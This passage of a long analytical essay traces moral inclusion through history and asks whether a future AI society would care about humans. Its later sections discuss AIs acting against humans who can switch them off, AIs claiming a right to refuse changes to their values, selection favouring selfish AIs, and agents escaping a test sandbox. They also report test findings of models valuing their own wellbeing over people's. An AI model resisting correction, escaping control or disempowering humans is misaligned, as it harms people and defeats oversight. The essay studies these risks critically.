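*Market exposure and human morality* (Enke, 2023), the largest test, used the folktales of 943 pre-industrial societies. It measured how often trade and money appeared in them, and how often universal values such as fairness appeared compared with group values such as obedience. A society one standard deviation higher on the market measure was on average 0.4 standard deviations higher on universalism. The link also held between neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart, which makes differences in climate or geography a less likely explanation. But markets accounted for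 only about 5 per cent of the variation in universalism, and a tale about a cheating merchant would count as much as one about an honest merchant.

Experiments also support this. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) describes one that tested whether 543 people in 13 Greenland villages would break rules. People who took part in markets treated anonymous strangers better than people who didn't, and those who didn't treated fellow villagers better than strangers. However, *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* found that students' empathy fell as China's economy became more market-based. These results are compatible, because a trader can deal fairly with strangers without feeling much for them.

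Slave traders are the obvious problem for Haskell's argument. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, points out that they were among the most sophisticated merchants of their time and had to plan across three continents. They argued publicly over how to organise the trade but never mentioned the suffering of the people they sold, and none joined the abolitionists. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, did join, but more than thirty years after he left the trade. Even among Quakers, reformers who were less involved in business had to pressure the successful merchants.

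The philosopher Richard Joyce raises another objection in *Distinguishing Friends from Enemies* (Cato Unbound, 2009). If an enemy's attack accidentally makes you rich, you will still hate him. Joyce thinks your sympathy for someone depends on believing that he means to help you, not on whether you both gain.

This theory predicts that concern will shrink when trade collapses or conquest looks more profitable. Wright adds that false beliefs can have the same effect. In *Why We Think They Hate Us* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he argues that most Westerners and Muslims had a lot to gain from one another, but the Muslims whom Westerners saw on television were mainly flag-burners and terrorists. Like bargaining theory, this theory also gives little basis for concern for anyone with nothing to trade.

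### Security and wealth

Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. In their chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Russell Powell use these fleas as a model for human morality. They think people become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs of disease, violence or fierce competition, and can become more inclusive when those signs are absent.

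Suppose that one stranger in twenty is dangerous, that meeting a harmless stranger gains you 2 units of welfare, and that meeting a dangerous one costs you 100. The average result of trusting a stranger is then:

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1

Suppose nineteen in twenty strangers are harmless, and meeting one of them brings a gain of 2. If meeting the twentieth brings a loss of more than 38, it is better to avoid all strangers. If police and doctors reduce that loss to 10, the average meeting brings a gain of 1.4, and trust becomes worthwhile even though the strangers are no nicer. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good. They add that people need only believe in a threat to turn against outsiders, so a politician can reverse moral gains by inventing one.

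The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found supporting evidence in the generations that grew up in rich democracies after 1945. His *Cultural Evolution* links their unusual security to greater tolerance of foreigners and gay people. *Trump and Populist-Authoritarian Parties* (Inglehart and Norris, 2017) attributes the later rise of xenophobic parties to the reverse process, as many people's incomes and job security declined and immigration increased. If security affects values this way, uneven gains in security could also help explain why countries' values have diverged in surveys.

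In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that each way of obtaining energy favours certain values. Foragers used less than about 10,000 kilocalories per person a day, counting fuel as well as food, and mostly lived as equals. Farmers used up to about 30,000 and accepted kings and forced labour, because large farming societies depended on hierarchy. Americans now use about 230,000, in an economy that works better with free workers and consumers. On this account, more energy first made people less equal and only later more equal. But Morris compares just three broad stages, so many other explanations could fit.

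Rich and secure societies have also excluded people. The southern United States was still segregated in the 1950s, when the country was the richest in the world, and Sweden went on sterilising people during decades of peace and rising prosperity. In *Butchering Benevolence*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer also points out a practical weakness in the theory. If people include outsiders only in good times, they will fail to do so when it matters most. He suggests building institutions that protect outsiders whatever people feel about them.

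### Struggle and institutions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks moral progress comes from solving problems in how people live together. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he describes a society that invites people to say how its practices harm them, investigates their complaints and changes the practices if the complaints are justified. Real societies have rarely done this willingly. Slaves, women and gay people usually had to organise before anyone took their complaints seriously.

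Law can then put the gains into practice before attitudes change. About 7 per cent of Mississippi's Black adults were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 per cent were two years later. The federal government had sent officials to register voters, and white Mississippians' attitudes had not changed that fast.

This explanation works badly for those who can't complain, like hens. Kitcher allows people to complain on their behalf, but a society that accepts such a complaint has already decided that hens matter. Something else, such as sympathy or argument, has to explain that decision.

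If struggle is the main cause, a group should lose ground when it can no longer organise, or when its opponents take over the institutions that protected it. This happened to Louisiana's Black voters after 1896.

### Germany from 1919 to 1945

The constitution Germany adopted in 1919 gave men and women basically the same civil rights and made those rights independent of religion. In 1933, the new Nazi government began to remove them. By 1945 it had murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. The table compares the main steps with the average number of registered unemployed in each year. The later figures understate unemployment because the government stopped counting some people without work, but unemployment clearly fell.

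| Year | Unemployed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 1.4 million | The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote |
| 1932 | 5.6 million | It won 37 per cent in July |
| 1935 | 2.2 million | The Nuremberg Laws took citizenship away from Jews |
| 1938 | 0.4 million | Mobs attacked Jews across the country, and police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to camps |
| 1941 | Labour shortage | German forces began murdering Jews en masse in the Soviet Union |

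The security theory explains the Nazi vote quite well but not the later persecution, which got worse as Germany grew richer and more powerful. Even the vote doesn't fully fit the theory. The unemployed turned more to the Communists, while much of the Nazis' support came from farmers and shopkeepers. The United States had similar unemployment but elected Franklin Roosevelt.

Buchanan and Powell can answer that belief in a threat is enough. Nazi propaganda described Jews as a deadly infection and as rats carrying plague, and Nazi leaders thought nations had to conquer or perish. This explanation fits the timing better, but almost every persecutor calls his victims dangerous, so the theory could explain nearly any persecution after the fact. Buchanan and Powell respond that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard for judging theories. To test their theory, researchers would still need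 to measure fear before the persecution began.

Germany's history counts against the view that education widens concern. Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, while the press was still free, and doctors joined the party at a very high rate. A Nazi manual told teachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". These children were learning to be impartial within a group, which Singer's critics say people can do. In Singer's defence, the regime banned opposing newspapers and tried to keep the killing secret, which suggests that it may have feared open argument. Buchanan and Powell similarly call dehumanising propaganda a backhanded tribute to inclusion, because it would be unnecessary if people had no scruples about killing other humans.

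Mutual advantage explains some of the change. German exports fell by more than half between 1929 and 1932, so Germans had less to lose by quarrelling with their customers. But Soviet trains were still delivering grain and oil to Germany when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Nazi leaders expected to gain more by seizing Ukraine's farmland than by buying its grain. As Joyce warned, reasoning may lead people to choose conflict when they expect to gain from it.

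Struggle and institutions best explain how fast Germany changed. Within six months of taking office in January 1933, Hitler had suspended civil liberties, banned the trade unions and outlawed every other party. In April a law dismissed most Jewish civil servants, so the state was enforcing exclusion. In early 1943 hundreds of non-Jewish women protested in Berlin's Rosenstrasse for the release of their Jewish husbands, and the police let most of the men go. Historians disagree about whether the protest caused the releases, but few other Jews had anyone who could protest for them. Struggle and institutions don't explain why so many Germans had voted for Hitler.

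The most plausible account combines two of these causes. Hardship and fear won the Nazis enough votes to be offered power, and control of the state then let them go much further than most of their voters had asked. None of the four theories gives a reason to think Germany would soon have corrected itself, and the regime ended only when foreign armies defeated it. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that continued moral progress is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

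### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Recent reversals are much smaller, but surveys track some of them year by year. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28 per cent in 2020 to 55 per cent in 2024, then fell to 30 per cent in 2025. Generational change is too slow to explain this swing. Perceived threat fits better, since illegal border crossings reached a record in late 2023 and had fallen to their lowest level in decades by mid-2025.

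The US government cut its annual limit on refugee admissions from 125,000 to 7,500 for the year to September 2026, even though the public had just become friendlier to immigrants. It reserved most of the places for white South Africans. A president can set this limit without a vote in Congress, and refugees can't vote, so they had very little institutional protection.

Support for same-sex marriage has also slipped, from 71 per cent of Americans in 2023 to 68 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup. Among Republicans it fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025. Economic insecurity is a poor explanation, because unemployment was low and same-sex marriage doesn't increase competition for jobs. Republicans probably followed party leaders and conservative media, which fits Buchanan and Powell's view that influential people can reverse moral gains.

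Laws elsewhere have moved in both directions. In 2025 Burkina Faso made gay sex a crime, and an appeal court in Trinidad and Tobago restored a ban that a judge had struck down in 2018. A court in Saint Lucia struck down a similar ban in 2025. Hungary banned Pride marches in March 2025, but in June at least 100,000 people marched through Budapest anyway. The Taliban took power in Afghanistan by force in 2021, and UNESCO estimated in 2025 that they were keeping about 2.2 million girls out of secondary school. Afghan women protested too, but the Taliban beat and jailed them.

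American gay couples have so far kept their right to marry. Congress protected existing marriages by law in 2022, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider its 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide.

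## Which criteria of inclusion would lead a society of AI agents to care about humans?

In every case so far, humans decided how to treat other humans or weaker animals. If AI agents come to run most of the economy and deal mainly with one another, they could form a society in which humans are the weaker party. Whether that society cared about humans would depend on its criterion of inclusion, the property or relation that qualifies a being for moral concern. Some criteria that protect people today would no longer protect them in such a society.

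### Would a smarter society be kinder?

The economist Scott Sumner thinks agents have become more ethical as they have become more intelligent, and he expects this to continue once AIs overtake humans. He defended this view in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a podcast debate about the danger from AI. In one of his examples, Nazis build an AI but fail to give it their values. Sumner thinks this AI would have more empathy for Jews than one that had learned those values well.

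The blogger Peter McCluskey replied in 2025 by dividing Sumner's argument into two claims. The first is that cooperative agents with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, which McCluskey thinks is more than 90 per cent likely. He is much less certain of the second, that these agents will cooperate with humans. Agents can cooperate with each other without helping outsiders, just as ants in a colony can work together without helping the beetles nearby.

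McCluskey suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens, since neither can match human intelligence. Many people pamper their cats but buy the cheapest chicken, although they know roughly how farms produce it. He doubts greater intelligence has improved how people treat either animal, and thinks greater wealth has helped only a little. He also suspects people are kind to dogs partly to signal to other people that they are cooperative, and sees no obvious reason for a superintelligence to do the same.

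Sumner could answer that people are still learning, and that a wiser society would stop farming chickens. But many German students and doctors joined the Nazis despite their education, so Sumner needs to explain why intelligence would do more to make AIs moral.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, identifies three assumptions behind the hope that intelligence will make AIs moral: there are moral truths that reason can discover, AIs acting on those truths would be good for humans, and AIs will choose to act on them. Hendrycks thinks each could be true but that it would be foolish to rely on all three.

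Some philosophers are more confident about the first and third assumptions. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man has made no factual mistake, but almost everyone thinks his attitude is irrational. If we can see this, a superintelligence could perhaps see that suffering matters whoever feels it, and change its goals. But Parfit's man is already well informed and consistent, so it isn't clear that making him cleverer would change his attitude. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but there may be many consistent sets, and humans matter in only some of them.

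### Seven criteria

The table compares seven criteria that an AI society might use. The third column shows whether humans would still qualify if AIs could do all human work better and more cheaply.

| Criterion | Do humans qualify? | If their labour is worthless? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity or kinship | Not by descent, partly by culture | No change | AIs are more like one another |
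| Reciprocity | Yes, while they are useful | No | They cost more than they contribute |
| Bargaining power | Yes, while they control chips and electricity | Yes, until they lose control | AIs have a reason to end that control |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Their interests get little weight |
| Rational agency | Most adults do | Yes | AIs owe them restraint but no help |
| Gratitude to makers | Some clearly do | Yes | AIs think they owe little |
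| Precaution | Yes, if AIs doubt that humans are sentient | Yes | Countless other beings qualify too |

### Similarity and kinship

Biologists explain much animal altruism by kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help relatives spreads when:

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so kin selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. A human and an AI have a relatedness of zero, so no gain is large enough. Hendrycks points out that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as humans treat cows. Two copies of one AI model are as alike as identical twins, so kinship would lead AIs to favour one another over humans.

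Humans are more likely to be included if similarity means having ideas in common. AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks they can absorb human moral habits from it. An AI might then see more of itself in people than farmers see of themselves in chickens. But shared culture is weak protection. German Jews had the same language, schools and books as their neighbours, and were still persecuted under the Nazis. Later AIs may also learn mostly from what other AIs write.

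### Reciprocity when work loses its value

Reciprocity is the criterion closest to the contractarian bargain, in which people who add nothing to the surplus from cooperation get no share of it. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could protect humans while AIs are about as capable as humans. Once AIs surpass humans, they would still have reasons to cooperate with one another, but humans would have little to offer them.

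Suppose an AI society uses 10 units of land, food and energy to support one woman for a year. At first, the AIs would need 30 units to do her job themselves, so her work saves them 30 units. The amount they would need then halves every year.

| Years later | Value of her work | Cost of supporting her | AIs' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
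| 5 | 0.9 | 10 | −9.1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 10 | −9.97 |

From the second year on, purely self-interested AIs would no longer support her, although she works as hard as ever. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, but this guarantees only that her work is worth something, which may be less than 10 units. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

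Savings could protect a human worker for longer than her job does. If she owns part of a power station, she can live on the income without working, as long as the AIs respect her ownership. They might respect it because secure property is useful to them too. But a society can strictly protect its members' property without protecting that of outsiders. American slave owners, for example, rarely stole from one another but denied property rights to the people they enslaved.

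If the AIs cared about her welfare, that could also make up for what they lose by supporting her. Suppose a unit of resources is worth one unit of welfare to the AIs, and a year of life is worth 100 units to her. They would then support her in year two if they gave her interests a weight above 0.025, and in year ten if the weight were above about 0.1.

Supporting humans might take only a tiny share of a rich AI society's income. Donor governments gave 0.26 per cent of national income in foreign aid in 2025. If an AI economy grew to a thousand times the size of today's world economy, the same share would be 2.6 times everything the world now produces. Even very weak concern could then keep every human in comfort, but it would have to be concern for humans in particular, and the AIs would have to want humans to live well more than they wanted to rule or use them.

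### Bargaining power

Humans own the chips and power stations that AIs run on, and decide which AIs to copy and which to retire. They could keep this control after their labour lost its value, just as a landlord can collect rent without working.

The ability to switch AIs off may get humans a share of what AIs produce, but it also gives AIs a reason to take that ability away. AIs that would have left harmless humans alone might act against humans who could switch them off. Humans would also find it hard to keep control if AIs ran the power stations and designed the chips.

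Any bargain between AIs and humans might leave out most people, because few people own chips or power stations. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help humans flourish, warns that AI values will by default serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them. An AI society could keep every agreement with its shareholders and still have no obligations to people with nothing to bargain with, such as a farmer in Malawi.

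### Sentience

Sentience is the criterion that humans meet most clearly. A woman who loses her job feels hunger as much as she did before, and newborns meet the criterion just as adults do. An AI society that cared about every sentient being would therefore care about all humans.

Being included for their sentience might not help humans much. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which argues that some AIs could count as persons, suggests that sentience may give a being only marginal standing. On its account, people's duties to animals might rest on sentience, but humans owe one another much more than good feelings. If AIs took the same view of humans, they might recognise our sentience in law, as Britain did for lobsters in 2022, but treat us much the same as before.

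Giving human welfare equal weight would not make humans safe either. Suppose the 10 units of resources that give the woman 100 units of welfare a year could instead run AIs that enjoy 1,000. An AI that wanted as much total welfare as possible would spend those resources on the AIs, even if it counted each unit of her welfare as much as theirs. Hendrycks likewise argues that utilitarian AIs might decide to replace humans with digital minds.

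This conclusion depends on digital minds being sentient, which the AIs might doubt, and on total welfare being all that matters. Hendrycks suggests that an AI unsure about ethics could imitate a parliament. It might give 40 per cent of the seats to utilitarianism, 30 per cent to Kantianism and 30 per cent to virtue ethics, according to how likely each is to be right. The Kantian members would refuse to let anyone kill humans, and the utilitarian members would want any humans who stayed alive to be happy, so they could agree to let humans live and to make them happy. This method protects humans only if humans matter morally under the theories that have seats.

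### Rational agency

Kantians believe that anyone who can reason deserves respect as an end and never merely as a means. Most adult humans can give reasons, make promises and object to how others treat them, and they could still do so without jobs. The ability to object is an important difference between humans and chickens, since a human can tell an AI what is wrong with its plans for her.

Even if AIs included any being that can reason, they could still decide that human reasoning doesn't count. A superintelligence might dismiss people who need a week to follow an argument it understands at once, as the Stoics dismissed animals. *Artificial Persons* presents personhood as a well-defined standing with political consequences, but that standing helps humans only if AIs set the threshold for it below human ability. Even then, newborns and people with very severe cognitive disabilities might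 not qualify.

The duties could also require little of AIs. Hendrycks thinks Kantian AIs would have to avoid lying to humans or killing them, but wouldn't necessarily care whether human lives went well. If AIs owned nearly everything, they could fulfil those duties while people went hungry. Kant recognised a duty to help others, so an AI that followed him more closely would do more for humans. But he left people much choice about whom to help and how much.

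Rawls asked people to choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. AIs that reasoned this way might protect the worst off, including humans. However, Hendrycks notes that people who try the exercise rarely imagine that they could be a cow. AIs might similarly fail to consider that they could be human.

### Gratitude to makers

Gratitude is a more durable reason than reciprocity for AIs to care about humans, because it depends on what humans did in the past. If AIs owe humans something for creating them, they still owe it after human labour becomes worthless.

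Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that AIs would care for humans the way people care for their parents. People may care for their parents because old people once passed on useful knowledge, and an artificial mind would have no such history. Van Belle also imagines a scorecard on which AIs grade humanity as a creator. Humans score well for investing money and building infrastructure, but badly for the purposes they give AI systems and for using them in war and fraud.

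An AI that saw itself as a product made for profit might think it owed its makers nothing more. It might also ask which humans made it. A chip engineer has a clear claim, and perhaps so do the millions of people whose writing was in the training data, but a child born thirty years later has none unless AIs thought they owed something to humanity as a whole.

### Precaution

Under a precautionary rule, AIs would protect any being that might be sentient. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle and cites the British law on octopuses and lobsters as an example. Humans would need this protection only if AIs doubted human sentience, which is possible. An AI that had no experiences might regard human talk about pain as meaningless, and one that had experiences might think only digital minds could have them.

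The weakness of a precautionary criterion is that it protects too many beings. Insects might be sentient, and so might vast numbers of simple AI programs, so humans would have to compete with all of them for resources. Treating one group cautiously can mean neglecting another. An AI might also apply precaution to its own safety and confine people because a few are dangerous. McCluskey can imagine AIs keeping humans safe at the expense of their happiness, and compares this to the way parents now restrict where children may wander.

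Under Van Belle's closely related insurance principle, AIs might preserve humans because human experience could have qualities that no machine can reproduce, such as heartbreak or enjoying a meal. That would be a reason to keep the human species, but keeping a few thousand people in a reserve might be enough to satisfy it.

### Would selection leave any room for concern?

Hendrycks argues more generally against relying on any of these criteria. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they survive and spread. AI systems vary, developers copy features from successful ones, and companies drop the ones that do badly. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be selfish. For example, an AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to make more money and more companies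 will adopt it. Likewise, an AI that spent resources on humans who were of no use to it would lose out to one that didn't.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient, because a dog that bites people may never get to breed. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Humans choose which AIs to develop and sell, and mostly want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could become dangerously selfish if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

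*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but finds the comparison with farm animals less comforting. Breeding cows for milk did not affect farmers' control over them. Developers, however, select AIs for cognitive ability, which may erode human control over them, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved.

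In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without getting harder to control. But a chess program has no information about people, while a general-purpose agent has to understand them to do its job. In a later post, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that today's AIs want nothing beyond what people have programmed them to do. One reader objected that agents running OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident suggests that human supervision can fail, though it was not evolution, which takes many generations of copying and selection.

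The breeding argument is a good answer to the claim that competition must make AIs selfish. It is less reassuring about humans' long-term security, because breeding protects humans only while they are the breeders, and so depends on their bargaining power. Breeders can also want vicious animals, and an army might choose AIs for how well they kill.

### Treating the weak as one hopes to be treated

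Van Belle offers eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for them. One resembles Sumner's view that beings that are more sentient are also more moral. Van Belle has low confidence in it, partly because power corrupts. The most hopeful principle is "recurprocity", in which Van Belle has high confidence. An AI that is stronger than humans may one day face a successor stronger than itself, so it could treat humans well in the hope that the successor will treat it well.

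This reason would still apply if humans had nothing to offer, and even a small chance that kindness works might be enough. Suppose being kind to humans lowers an AI's payoff by 10 units, a stronger successor has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and bad treatment by that successor would lower the payoff by 1,000 units. Kindness is then worthwhile if, should the successor appear, it reduces the chance of bad treatment by more than 2 percentage points, because 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10.

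Even those 2 points are hard to explain. The successor doesn't exist yet, so it can't promise anything. Once it exists, it may care only about how the older AI treated other AIs, not how it treated humans. The older AI might also help design its successor, and could then simply make it loyal. Humans have heard versions of the Golden Rule for more than two thousand years and can easily imagine stronger aliens, but they seldom apply the rule to the animals they eat, and it would be very bad for humans if an AI treated them the way they treat weaker beings.

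By contrast, another of Van Belle's high-confidence principles, gradualism, would lead AIs to give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species, including humans. An AI could follow both principles by treating humans as well as it expected a successor to treat an inferior, which might not be very well.

Researchers could at least observe how AIs treat weaker agents. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" modelled on how humans treat animals. One item is whether an AI stops cleaning to rescue a toy robot. The paper counts both the ability to care for weaker agents and the ability to exploit them as signs of general intelligence. If that is right, a more intelligent AI would be better at both, and we couldn't predict from its intelligence which it would choose.

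### Would an AI delete its care for humans?

Sekatskaya describes two ways AIs could come to care about humans without being forced to. If moral truths exist, AIs might discover them as mathematicians discover theorems. Otherwise, AIs might develop similar values because cooperation requires them, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, which any social species would need. This supports McCluskey's claim that AIs will cooperate, but it doesn't show that their group would include humans.

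An advanced AI could also rewrite itself, so it would keep its care for humans only if it chose to. Sekatskaya asks why it wouldn't delete that care once humans were in its way, and answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would end your compassion for babies and might make you enjoy killing them. You would refuse the pill even if someone offered you a reward and nobody would punish you, because you care about babies now and know what you might do to them afterwards. Similarly, an AI that cared about humans would see a change that endangered them as a bad outcome.

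The argument can explain why an AI that already cares about humans would keep caring, but not how an AI would start to care. Any other AI would have just as good a reason to protect its own values, so one that was indifferent to humans would refuse a pill that made it kind.

Sekatskaya adds that the care must be part of the AI's identity, and that AIs must have a right to refuse changes others try to make to them. She thinks an AI that only pretends to care under threat will stop when it can. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly separates rules designers impose from "AI's own ethics", which an AI would have to derive, intend to follow and be able to revise. But an AI that can revise its ethics can also stop including humans in them. And if AIs had the right to refuse changes, humans could no longer correct one whose care turned out to be fake.

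The pill may also be too crude a comparison. Few people would give up all compassion, but many manage to care less about the animals they eat. An AI could make a similarly narrow change, keeping its concern for other AIs while reducing its concern for humans in steps that might each seem too small to refuse.

Competition is a further problem, because a few AIs that took the pill could eventually outnumber those that refused. Hendrycks calls the extreme version "fitness convergence", in which AIs that can edit their own values come to value only survival and spread. Suppose one AI in a thousand deletes its care for humans, and such AIs multiply 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest. They would make up half the population after about 73 generations. If deleting that care gave an advantage of only 0.1 per cent, it would take about 6,900 generations.

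Boudry and Friederich would object that intelligent AIs could plan how they change instead of letting blind competition decide their future. AIs that cared about humans could look for any that had stopped caring and refuse to trade with them or copy them. They might do this for their own safety too, if an AI that had deleted its whole conscience also threatened other AIs. They would have much less reason to act against one that had deleted only its concern for humans, and Hendrycks thinks millions of AI generations could pass in a single human lifetime.

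## Whom do present AI systems favour?

Nobody has yet observed AI agents competing and copying themselves over hundreds of generations. The AIs that researchers can test are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing and then receive further training towards behaviour chosen by the companies that develop them. A model's concern for humans therefore comes partly from human writing and partly from deliberate design, not from AIs dealing with one another. Present models are weak evidence about the long run for this reason, but they are still relevant because an AI society would probably start from systems like them.

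### Inherited and designed concern

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training did so. Models apparently learn this bias from human writing, and later training can weaken it. But "we" in these sentences could mean AIs or people, so the results don't show which of the two a model would favour.

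The best-documented example of designed concern is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, including care for the people it talks to and the people its actions affect. When a request could cause harm, the factors Claude should weigh include the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. With other AI systems, Claude should keep "the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans".

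Anthropic doesn't rely on this care alone, because training may have given Claude flawed values without anyone noticing. The constitution therefore generally asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims. The document is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but its models may behave differently. Several Claude models are listed as contributors, so AIs already have a small part in choosing the values of later AIs.

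### Do models prefer text written by models?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour goods that other models describe. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of descriptions in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

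| Item | Human assistants | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Better writing could explain some of the models' preference, since the human assistants also liked GPT-4's summaries of papers and films. It doesn't explain the product results well, because the assistants mostly chose the human-written versions. But only six assistants judged each type of item, and when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, people and models chose its film summaries almost equally often.

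The models might prefer a familiar style. Nobody told them who had written each description, so they could have favoured model-written text without favouring AIs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data and found that models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. The models seem to share a taste for a certain kind of prose, with no detectable further preference for their own. The order of the descriptions also mattered a great deal. In the runs that recorded it, a typical model made about 40 per cent of its choices by position, regardless of which description was there.

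Hiring may be different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, found that models screening résumés preferred ones they had written themselves to those by humans or other models, even when the quality of the content was held constant. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68 to 88 per cent. Other recent results are more mixed. Żatuchin cites a 2026 experiment in which twenty models judged answers of equal quality; eight favoured their own and nine marked them down. In another experiment, rewriting all the answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

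All five models in the original experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of it on 2026 models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that newer models can recognise a human or AI author from a single text. They could therefore discriminate more deliberately, but they might use this ability to favour people, to disfavour them or for neither purpose.

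### How many lives for one?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between paired outcomes drawn from a set of 500. They then looked for a set of values that explained the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and contradictory cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest.

The most striking results concern OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. It also valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of *N* lives of a given kind is:

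*a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the model's preferences depend on the number of lives, and *b* is the value of a single life. Suppose *a* is the same for both countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.26 American lives. If *a* is only 0.1, the same gap makes it worth ten. An extreme exchange rate may therefore come from a model that barely distinguishes one death from ten, rather than one that strongly favours the Japanese.

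The values also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with fifty outcomes on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed, and saving lives still came above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for a tenth of pairs the ratio was above about 22. When writing the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

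These newer results make any single exchange rate hard to trust, including GPT-4o's. Trhlik and colleagues compared deaths, money, animals and what happens to AIs. They did not repeat the comparison between a model's wellbeing and a person's, so that finding still comes from tests of older models.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models from different companies had more similar values. They suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, the similarity comes from diffusion from a common source, and ten models that agree about human lives may be closer to one independent case than to ten.

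### Models and animals

Present models treat animals much like the people who wrote their training data do. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested them for speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. On a standard questionnaire, most models scored slightly less speciesist than the average person. But they often accepted or elaborated on statements about pigs, cows and chickens, while almost always refusing to accept similar statements about cats, dogs or dolphins. This resembles the human habit of caring more about pets than about farmed animals.

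Most such tests examine only what a model writes. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that they don't measure whether the same concern affects a model's actions once it has tools. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested models' actions in a simulated corn harvest. Nine models each directed two tractors, and when an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it for free or pay for the fuel to swerve.

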